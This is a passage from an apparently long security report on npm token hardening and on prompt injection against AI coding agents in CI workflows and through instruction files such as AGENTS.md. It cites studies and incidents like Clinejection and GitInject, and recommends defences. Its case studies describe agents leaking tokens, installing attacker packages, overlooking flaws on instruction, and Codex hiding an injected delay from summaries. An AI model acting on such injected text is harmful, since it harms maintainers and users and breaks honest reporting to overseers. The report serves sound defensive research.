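After the September 2025 attacks, GitHub planned to introduce tokens that expire after seven days, according to SecurityWeek. In November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set the maximum lifetime at 90 days. That limit removes forgotten tokens but does little against a worm, which needs only minutes. The update also made new publishing tokens require 2FA unless the owner selects the bypass, which many CI jobs need.

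GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that logging in from the command line now gives a developer a two-hour session instead of a long-lived token. Publishing during the session requires 2FA. But existing packages kept their 2FA settings, so the new default does not apply to the established packages that most projects depend on.

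The bypass tokens are the main remaining weakness. Until 31 July 2026, a thief could use a stolen token to create more tokens or add a new maintainer, and so keep access after the owner revoked the original. GitHub then blocked both actions and also stopped the tokens from changing trusted-publishing entries (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). The tokens can still be used to publish directly, but GitHub aims to end that in January 2027.

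In *Strengthening npm security* (2025), GitHub told people setting up 2FA to use passkeys instead of one-time codes from an app. A fake login page can collect a code and pass it on, but it cannot do this with a passkey, which is tied to a particular website. Neither method protects a release workflow that publishes without a person involved.

**Approval.** Staged publishing adds human approval to that process. The workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). An owner can limit a trusted-publishing entry to staging, and npm then rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. With that limit in place at TanStack, the malicious versions would have waited in the queue, and a maintainer could have noticed that nobody had planned a release.

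Since September, a package can have several trusted-publishing entries. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that npm accepts a request if any entry matches. A strict entry for normal releases therefore offers no protection if the owner has also left a lax one for test versions. New entries allow staging by default, and owners must opt in to direct publishing.

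Projects that cannot use trusted publishing can create a token that only stages releases. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) notes that such a token can still mark versions as deprecated and move a package's distribution tags, the labels that determine which version people get by default. A thief could not use the token to publish new malware, but might be able to send users back to an old version with a known flaw.

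PyPI, the Python registry, acted earlier on several of these points. According to Robert, it has offered trusted publishing since 2023 and required 2FA since January 2024. It also freezes releases after fourteen days, which should make it harder to add a malicious file to an old version that people already trust. These measures did not prevent the April attack on elementary-data, in which the project's normal release pipeline published the malicious version to PyPI.

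## AI agents in CI that read text from strangers

The attacker who took over elementary-data's release pipeline had to write a comment that a shell would run as a command. A project can prevent this by passing the comment to the script as plain data. That protection fails when the workflow contains an AI agent, because the agent is meant to interpret the text. The agent can therefore follow instructions written in ordinary English in an issue title, and it does so with the workflow's permissions.

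Maintainers use AI agents in CI to sort new issues, label pull requests, summarise long discussions and draft release notes. Much of this work involves reading text from strangers. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public projects. GitHub's December block on `pull_request_target` doesn't cover workflows triggered by new issues.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a report published by Aikido in December 2025, was an early warning. Google was using its coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort issues in the Gemini CLI repository. The workflow gave the model the text of each issue and let it view, comment on and edit issues. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido opened an issue that complained about a login button and also contained instructions for the model. The model followed them and wrote the job's tokens into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the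 repository had been public.

The workflow passed the issue text through variables, which is the usual way to stop text from being run as commands, but the text still reached the model. Limiting the model to a few tools did not help either, because permission to edit an issue was enough to publish a secret. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

### Two routes from an issue to an action

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) named this kind of flaw in May, in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They describe two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", outside text enters the agent's prompt and steers how the agent uses its own tools. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences the agent's answer, and a later script acts on that answer.

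The paper's example is a workflow that labels new issues in the repository of OpenAI's Codex. One job gives Codex the title and text of an issue and asks for a list of suitable labels, and the next job applies them. Suppose someone reports a crash and adds a sentence asking for the label "documentation". If Codex includes that label in its list, the second job attaches it to the issue. The damage is trivial, but the job has used its permission to edit issues to apply a label that the reporter chose. This is Prompt-to-Script; it would be Prompt-to-Agent if the sentence got Codex itself to read a file or run a program during the first job.

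Taking tools away from the agent prevents only Prompt-to-Agent. In Prompt-to-Script, the confused deputy is the later script, which holds the authority, so even a model with no tools can pass an outsider's choice to it.

Two official examples contained more serious versions of this mistake. In Google's example workflow for sorting issues, the model returned issue numbers as well as labels. The script checked the labels but not the numbers, so the text of one issue could change the labels on another. GitHub's template for summarising new issues pasted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so a stray quotation mark could turn the rest of the summary into further commands. This was the same flaw as in elementary-data, except that the attacker's text passed through a model first. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows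 that had copied the old version.

### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues began with reusable actions, because an action's author decides what its users can restrict. They collected nearly all of their candidates from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and could analyse 1,033 of them. A language model classified each action from its files and documentation. Two researchers checked 100 records by hand and agreed with the model on 95.9 per cent of the entries.

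Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a workflow's owner control who may call them. That total includes 301 actions that don't use a language model, but even if all 21 are among the other 732, they make up less than 3 per cent of that group.

The researchers next gathered 13,392 workflows, from 10,792 repositories, that use at least one AI-assisted action. They wrote TaintAWI, a program that traces text through a workflow file without running it. It starts from the fields that an outsider can fill in, such as an issue's title, and follows them into a prompt. It assumes that the outsider can influence whatever the model returns, and follows that output into later scripts. Finally, it discards any path that an outsider cannot reach, for example because the workflow runs only for people with write access. TaintAWI found a path in 881 workflows, discarded 362 of them and reported the other 519.

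The researchers reviewed all 519 reports and confirmed 496, meaning they judged the flaw exploitable by someone who can open issues, submit pull requests or comment, but cannot change the workflow, the repository's settings or its secrets. They did not attack the 496 workflows or test whether each model would follow instructions in an outsider's text. They acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, perhaps because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails.

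The confirmed cases also differ widely in how much harm they could do. In 391 of them, the outsider's text could influence a change on GitHub, which may be only a label or a comment. In 307, the text could reach a shell or another tool. Some cases fall into both groups.

Other people had already reported 153 of the confirmed cases, which were still unfixed, and the other 343 were new. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had at least one star or a record of a successful run. The other 156 presumably had neither, so many may be experiments that nobody uses. Of the 187 repositories, 102 had no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first asked their maintainers to set one up. The researchers sent full reports to the other 85.

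They received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. Those 24 are the best outside check on the study, but they are only about 5 per cent of the confirmed cases, and maintainers who disagreed may not have replied.

### The effect of caller limits

Most of the confirmed cases did not involve an agent with its own tools. Of these cases, 419 were Prompt-to-Script and 103 were Prompt-to-Agent, with 26 counted in both groups. GitHub's ai-inference, which mainly sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, appears in 393 cases. The table compares the popularity of five actions with their number of confirmed cases, using counts from Wang and colleagues.

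| Action | Workflows that use it | Can it limit callers? | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | Yes | 13 |
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | No | 393 |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | Yes | 14 |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | No | 31 |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | No | 20 |

By default, Anthropic's main action and OpenAI's run only for people with write access, and this default seems to provide most of the protection. About one in 400 workflows with Anthropic's main action had a confirmed flaw, compared with one in eleven for the company's base action, which doesn't limit who can trigger it. Of the 362 workflows that TaintAWI cleared, 306 were safe only because of a limit built into the action, and 27 were safe only because of a check the workflow's author had added.

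The comparison probably makes Anthropic's main action look safer than it is, though. TaintAWI looks for outside text that the workflow file inserts into a prompt, so it can miss an issue that the agent fetches itself. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text, which they consider safer. Daelman is much less optimistic. In Aikido's tests of Claude workflows that anyone could start, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude had gathered the text with its own tools. Fetching the issue separately keeps it out of the owner's instructions, but the model still reads it, so Daelman's view is more convincing for an agent with powerful tools.

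Limits on who can trigger the action also depend on the people who set up the workflow. OpenAI's own labelling workflow let anyone trigger its action, as did the workflow in the best-documented attack of this kind.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, weeks after Aikido's warning, its maintainers added a CI workflow in which Claude analysed and answered new issues. They let any GitHub user start it, which is understandable because a triage agent restricted to known contributors would miss most bug reports. They also gave Claude a shell and tools to edit files and read web pages.

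The workflow's repository token could read the code and write to issues, but could not change the code. These permissions did not restrict the job's access to the cache it shared with a release workflow. The same was true at TanStack five months later.

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explained how a single issue could lead to a malicious release. The attacker would write an issue title that persuaded Claude to install a package prepared for the attack. The package's install script would then run the attacker's code without giving Claude a chance to inspect it. That code would fill the cache with junk until GitHub dropped the legitimate entries, then save its own files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looked up. When the workflow restored those files, they would run there and copy the publishing tokens.

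On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added the workflow, GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. This unintentionally made the attack easier, because an attacker could now replace the cache entries within minutes.

Cline's nightly tokens could also publish the stable version. This left the stable version exposed, even though the production release workflow did not use the cache and production releases needed a maintainer's approval. The extension tokens had this access because Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX issue tokens for a publisher rather than for a single extension. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and stable versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

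Three accounts cover what happened next. Khan's includes his correspondence with the company. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) covers the unauthorised release. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI agent to help reconstruct the attacker's activity from public GitHub records.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow | Cline |
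| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer | Khan |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues appear in a public copy of the repository | Bargury |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline | Khan |
| 28 January | A stranger opens an issue with injected text in Cline's real repository | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in an unusual way | Khan |
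| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes | Cline |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the publishing tokens | Khan |
| 17 February | An intruder publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program | Cline |

### What is known about the attacker's route

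Khan tested the start of the route in a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He worked out the later steps from Cline's workflow files and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere, and did not report trying them on Cline's real releases.

Cline's postmortem matches Khan's account of the configuration and the route, though it describes the route only as something an attacker "could" do. It confirms that an intruder had the npm token and published with it, but does not establish how the intruder got it.

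Bargury's reconstruction fills much of that gap. He recovered a deleted issue from an archive of public GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened it on 28 January, with a title modelled on Khan's public tests. The account closed the issue five minutes later, changed the title to "user error" and kept opening similar issues until 31 January. That day, Cline's nightly releases began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as typical of Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks.

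The sequence of events fits together well, and the triage agent is the most likely way in. But the public evidence doesn't show the token leaving the nightly job or directly connect the account that opened the issue in January with the upload in February. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter, because the same account had probed a test repository at the software company New Relic and the release contained no malware. This is plausible, but these facts are better evidence of the account's habits than of who used the token.

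Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a different order of events, with the flaw exploited eight days after Khan disclosed it. That can't be right as it stands, because Cline removed the workflow on the day of the disclosure. The intruder must have taken the token before the disclosure or in the half hour between it and the removal. Khan's article therefore probably did not cause the theft, although his public test repository may have helped the attacker. His private reports had achieved nothing for more than five weeks.

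### The token that Cline failed to revoke

When Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked an organisation management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working.

The intruder used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. The only changes were a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later because it came from a user account instead of a workflow and had no provenance. The version still stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times.

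Likhith also says that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing. If so, Cline had adopted the safer method but left an old token valid. That doesn't quite match Cline's postmortem, which lists trusted publishing among the changes made after the attack. Cline may have used trusted publishing for stable releases and the token for nightly ones, which could explain the discrepancy.

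Cline and Likhith also disagree about the harm. Cline calls the release benign and its effect on users low. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it keeps running in the background, can execute commands and has access to the user's files. He also cites a critical flaw in older versions, but the script installed the latest version, which should have included the fix. Cline's description of the outcome is fair, but that outcome depended on the intruder, who could have used the same token to publish a program that steals credentials.

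Cline removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Its postmortem describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". GitHub's June change to caches would now stop an attacker from moving from the triage job to the nightly release, but a stranger could still run code in the triage job and use any credentials they found there.

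### How vendors have changed their agents

In March 2026, Anthropic changed its action to protect credentials when a workflow is open to people without write access. Programs that Claude starts in such a workflow no longer receive the Anthropic key, cloud credentials or the tokens a job uses to request an identity token. This should make it harder for a stranger who gets Claude to run a command to obtain a cloud role or publish a package. The programs still receive the repository token, because many workflows need it to call GitHub.

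Microsoft (2026) found a gap in this protection. Claude's file-reading tool runs inside the main process, which keeps the Anthropic key for its own requests. In a test workflow, an outsider's text led Claude to read the key and reveal it, despite the model's training against disclosing secrets and GitHub's automatic filter for known keys. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May.

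Microsoft had started investigating after it saw injection attempts in public repositories. In one, the attacker hid instructions in an issue so that they were invisible to people viewing the page but still reached a model. In another, someone disguised an attack as a feature request, and an AI agent prepared a change that would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising, since this happened in a copy of the project. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change, unless the project merged such changes automatically.

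Checks on who can start an agent have sometimes failed too. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a bypass of the permission check in Anthropic's action. Anthropic's own repository for the action used the vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could have changed the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reported a subtler problem in August. When someone adds a label to start the agent, the action checks that they have write access and ignores comments posted after the trigger. In one version, the two checks referred to different events, so the agent could read text added after the authorised trigger.

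Elad Meged of Novee Security found related flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that in each case one part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark while using more authority than the mark was meant to cover. Hardy's output code went wrong in much the same way.

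Meged tested workflows in the vendors' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the companies shipped similar default configurations to their customers, who could inherit the flaws. Anthropic needed several patches to fix its share of the flaws.

In April, Google announced a stricter version of Gemini CLI in an advisory that OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) lists with the maximum severity score of 10. When earlier versions ran unattended, as they do in CI, they automatically trusted the folder they were working in and loaded settings from it. In a workflow that reviews pull requests, a stranger may have written those settings. An owner must now mark the folder as trusted first, which broke some existing workflows. According to Miggo, which reproduces the advisory, the agent had also ignored the owner's detailed list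 of permitted commands when it ran in "yolo" mode.

After the report from Wang and colleagues, Google corrected its example workflow and updated its security guidelines with advice on limiting callers. More than 100 other workflows had adopted that example or a close variant.

By default, OpenAI's action limits who can start it and removes Codex's administrator rights on the runner. Daelman wrote that a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if its owner has switched off both protections. That is true of stealing secrets from the runner, but a stranger who can start the labelling workflow can influence a label even if Codex has no administrator rights. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises owners to run the agent as the last step of a job, so that later steps don't inherit anything it changed.

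Restricting who can start an agent works well when the agent reviews code at a maintainer's request. It is a poor fit for issue triage, where the useful input comes from people without write access. A maintainer can read each issue and then start the agent by hand, but this takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Some owners instead tell the model to treat everything in an issue as data. Microsoft recommends this as an extra layer of protection. Wang and colleagues do not count it as a guard, because the model that must follow the instruction also reads the attacker's text.

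Microsoft's main advice is a "Rule of Two". A workflow should have at most two of three things: untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. A labelling workflow must read untrusted text and change labels, so it should have no access to secrets, but calling a commercial model usually requires a key, which is a secret.

An owner can avoid most of this risk by splitting the work into two jobs. The first sends the issue to a model that has no tools, and the second, which never receives the issue's text, applies the labels. The second job should take the issue's number from GitHub instead of from the model, and reject any label that is not on a fixed list. A stranger who manipulates the model's output can then only put a wrong label on their own issue.

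## Instruction files and tools that AI agents trust

A fixed list of labels protects a triage job because the owner decides in advance what the model's answer can do. An agent that reviews code or works on a laptop needs much more freedom, and it takes much of its guidance from project files, some of which can come from outsiders.

### How an agent ranks what it reads

Developers call the program around the model the harness. It gathers everything the model reads and sorts it into messages with different roles. AI companies train their models to follow the higher-ranking role when two instructions conflict. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, list OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In a coding agent, this produces roughly the following order:

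1. The maker's rules, which the harness sends as the system prompt.
2. Instruction files from the project's owner.
3. The user's request.
4. Material the agent reads during the task, such as source code, web pages and the output of commands.

The second and third levels often overlap. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex both put instruction files in a user message. Claude Code adds a note that these instructions override its default behaviour. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI normally ranks a project's instruction file higher, alongside the maker's rules.

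The low rank of tool output is meant to stop a web page from redirecting an agent. It also gives instruction files great influence over the agent's work, as Xu and Wu showed with 40 small Python projects. In each project, an outdated instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

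The experiment shows that an agent can notice something odd about an instruction file and follow it anyway. The instructions were harmless, so the result does not show that either agent would obey a malicious one. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an instruction file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

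Agents also trust some ordinary files more than others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same unsafe instructions in different parts of a project. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often when they were in a README or to-do file as when they were in a code or data file.

The harness recognises an instruction file by its name and location, which don't show who wrote it. This usually works on the project's main branch, because only people with write access can change the file there. But a workflow that reviews a pull request from a fork often fetches the proposed version of the whole project. If the outsider who opened the pull request has added or edited an AGENTS.md, the harness loads it with the owner's authority before the agent looks at the change. The outsider can then set the rules for the review of their own code. Tymshare's compiler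 had a similar problem with file names.

Text can also move from a lower level to a higher one after an agent has started work. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in all 12 agents they studied, and the makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions that reduce the risk.

### GitInject's tests in real workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., June 2026, later revised) tested whether outsiders could exploit instruction files in practice. For each run, its software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real AI workflow and opens a pull request or issue that contains an attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other project. The software checks what happened and deletes the repository.

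The tests covered eleven attack scenarios in five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each combination of attack and model had five runs. Two kinds of attack used instruction files. One got the agent to reveal a credential, and the other got it to overlook a security flaw.

For the second kind, the pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that placed such flaws outside the scope of the review. Claude reported other problems but not this flaw. Without the instruction file, Claude found it.

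The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, leaving out one attack that only ran up the owner's bill.

| Model | Attacks in pull-request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
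| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models failed both instruction-file tests, although six of the nine resisted every attack in pull-request or issue text. The researchers also gave the seven vulnerable models the same requests in pull-request text, and in ten of the fourteen comparisons the attack succeeded only when the request was in the instruction file. The difference was therefore not due to more persuasive requests in the instruction files.

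The wording of the attacks also made little difference. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had another model rephrase two attacks ten times each. Every version worked when placed in the instruction file, and none worked in the pull-request text.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, so a model can refuse a harmful instruction even when it carries the owner's authority. But general ability does not guarantee this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, resisted all four attacks in ordinary text but followed both instruction files. Even Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to an attack that ran up the owner's bill by using a very long pull-request description to keep the model working, at a cost of up to $1.11 per pull request.

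The instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the agent also revealed a token in response to ordinary pull-request text, which it had refused to do on GitHub and GitLab.

It is less clear how far an outsider could get in the Claude and Codex workflows. Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` so it would receive secrets, but kept the ordinary `pull_request` trigger for the other two. That trigger gives forks no secrets or write access, and the paper does not explain how these agents got their model keys or permission to post comments. The results still show how the agents treat an instruction file, but the full attacks may need a less restrictive set-up than `pull_request` provides for forks.

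### Why simulators missed most of the attacks

Researchers often test agents in simulators, which only simulate running the agent's commands. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with real GitHub runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack worked on GitHub in fourteen of these combinations. AgentDojo missed ten of the fourteen, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

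Tests on a simulated runner can understate how often attacks succeed, mainly because the simulator lacks the files and credentials of a real runner. For example, GitHub's checkout action stores the job's token on the runner by default. An agent that looks for that token in a simulator finds nothing, and the simulator records a failed attack.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the real results in almost 80 per cent of cases because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 55 did. A security test can therefore look fairly accurate without detecting any successful attacks.

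Simulators can also raise false alarms. AgentDojo predicted success for eight attacks that the real system blocked. In a separate test, an attack worked from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the job when the attack came from a fork.

### Defences for automated reviews

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave each protected agent five ordinary review tasks to see how useful it remained.

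| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Stop the checkout action from storing the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Limit the commands the agent can run | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token setting, command limits and Markdown removal | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
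| Refuse to review outsiders' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Refusal of outsiders plus the three-part combination | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The token setting, `persist-credentials: false`, is the easiest to recommend because it had no downside in these tests. It stops attacks that depend on the stored token but does not protect other credentials, such as Google's model key. Limiting the agent's commands also protects that key. Neither measure stops an attacker from getting the agent to overlook a flaw, because that does not require the agent to run a command.

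The researchers recommend combining the token setting, command limits and the removal of Markdown files. This combination doesn't stop an attacker from running up the owner's bill or from using pull-request text to persuade the agent to approve a flawed change. In the main tests, the second attack worked only against GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a project with a more resistant model may be left with only the billing problem.

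Refusing to review outsiders' pull requests stopped all nine attacks because the agent never saw them. But it also removes much of the reason for a public project to have an automated reviewer, and it does not help if a malicious instruction file is already on the main branch.

Removing Markdown files prevents the agent from reviewing documentation changes and from reading the owner's real instructions. Agents can also load guidance from other file types, and agent developers keep adding more. The researchers did not test those types.

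A more precise solution is to load instruction files from the owner's branch and treat the proposed versions as material to review. Anthropic has done this for some files. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* describes how an outsider's pull request could include a settings file that Claude's GitHub action accepted automatically, and how that file could add a tool that ran the outsider's code on the runner. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 of the action restores the project's tool settings and its `.claude` folder from the owner's branch before Claude starts. The advisory does not specify whether this covers a CLAUDE.md in the main folder.

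GitHub moved in the opposite direction with its own reviewer, Copilot, which since July 2026 has read AGENTS.md and other instruction files from the branch that contains the proposed change (GitHub, 2026). This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, which is useful when they already have write access. It is unclear whether this also applies to forks. If it does, an outsider could try to influence the review of their own pull request.

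### Five runs and newer models

Five runs per combination are enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to measure how often it occurs. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still work up to 43.4 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attack that worked all five times might have a true success rate as low as 56.6 per cent. The clean results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging but do not rule out fairly frequent failures. Each model also faced only two instruction-file attacks.

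GPT-5.4 did worse in another test, so a model's resistance in one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examined agents working in poisoned repositories and found that attacks succeeded most often when Codex used GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Across all the agents, attacks succeeded most often and produced the fewest warnings when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests.

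The best recent evidence about real attacks comes from issues, pull requests and comments rather than instruction files. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million of these items for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use for triage, review or CI. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had studied the project's workflow.

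The researchers then tried the 43 attacks on five models in an offline test. Four models never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, carried out 19 per cent of the attacks. No attack worked after the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. Maintainers can do the same before passing an issue to an agent, although this would not stop an attack written in visible text.

About two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found came from projects coordinating their own agents. One agent might leave a hidden note that it had claimed a task, for another agent to read later. This use grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can write such a note, so an outsider could forge an approval if an agent accepts the note without checking who wrote it.

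### Agents that run under the developer's account

On a workstation, an agent usually runs under the developer's own account. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a capability-based design for coding agents, points out that an unrestricted shell command has all of the user's privileges. A CI job has a limited token and, on GitHub's own runners, a machine that is deleted afterwards, whereas a laptop keeps its logins and files from one task to the next.

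In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the risk in mid-2025 with a test system called AIShellJack. They added malicious instructions to the kind of rule files that developers download from public collections. They then asked the agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot to work on real projects and recorded the commands the agents ran. The 314 test cases covered 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords and creating new user accounts.

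When Cursor chose the model automatically, 67 to 84 per cent of the attacks worked, depending on the project. In a comparison of editors and models on one project, the lowest success rate was 41 per cent, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 84 per cent figure comes from tests in which the researchers switched on automatic approval of commands, ran each test once and counted some attempts that did not fully succeed as successes. A manual check found that about 90 per cent of the attacks counted as successful carried out the whole malicious action. The results also depended strongly on how the file presented the request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, some versions worked almost every time and others hardly ever.

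The study used Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so its percentages do not describe today's agents. A further test showed a problem with asking users to approve commands. The agent put harmful code into the project's source files in 277 of 314 cases, and that code could run later when the developer started the program, even if they had never approved a suspicious command.

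A more recent case shows that malicious instruction files still work against current tools. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an AGENTS.md file that it had found in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to a tool server of the attacker's choice and install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the package before installation, and npm later removed it.

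Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there with Codex, and a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything. The researchers didn't know whether this file had arrived that way.

In Forever's reproduction, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The researchers also tested Claude Code with a similar CLAUDE.md. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code changed its settings to connect to the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tests required different actions.

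Forever argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, since trusting the current folder and letting websites save files are both normal features. That seems too pessimistic, because an agent could ask the user again when a new instruction file appears in a folder the user trusted earlier.

PromptArmor, a security company, describes a related weakness in Codex, in which the trust a user grants to a project also covers later changes to it. A user might download a safe project and mark its folder as trusted. If a later update adds a malicious settings file, Codex may apply the earlier decision to the new file.

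Trust prompts also cover only certain files. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack that used a README to recommend a script for security testing. When the user asked the agent to test the project's security, the agent ran the script, which started the attacker's program. Claude Code shows a trust warning for some settings files, and Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through such files. A README does not trigger that warning because almost every project has one.

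Some malicious project files can run code without an AI agent. Google Cloud describes a settings file for Cursor, found in a folder named "coding-challenge", that could download and run hidden code when the user opened the project. A Mandiant analyst confirmed the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers.

### Malware that uses the victim's AI tools

An attacker who can already run code on a machine may still find an agent useful. The malicious Nx packages of August 2025, which also began the cloud break-in described earlier, looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer. The packages ran any they found with permission checks switched off and had them search for files that might contain secrets. The victim's own AI tools could do some of the searching, so the attackers did not have to write a search program for every kind of file.

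The malware was a Trojan horse that already had the developer's rights. The AI tools helped it but gave it no new authority, so this was not a confused-deputy attack in the strict sense. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests might have made the search less effective, but the malware could still have searched for files without the AI tools.

NVIDIA tested a way for a malicious package to keep influencing an agent. The package checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's programs and not mention it in summaries or pull requests. The package could have changed the code directly, but a developer might be less likely to suspect an attack when Codex makes the change as part of its normal work.

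A developer who finds such a package therefore needs to remove it and check the project's instruction files. Otherwise the agent may keep following instructions that the package left there.

### Tool servers that hold tokens

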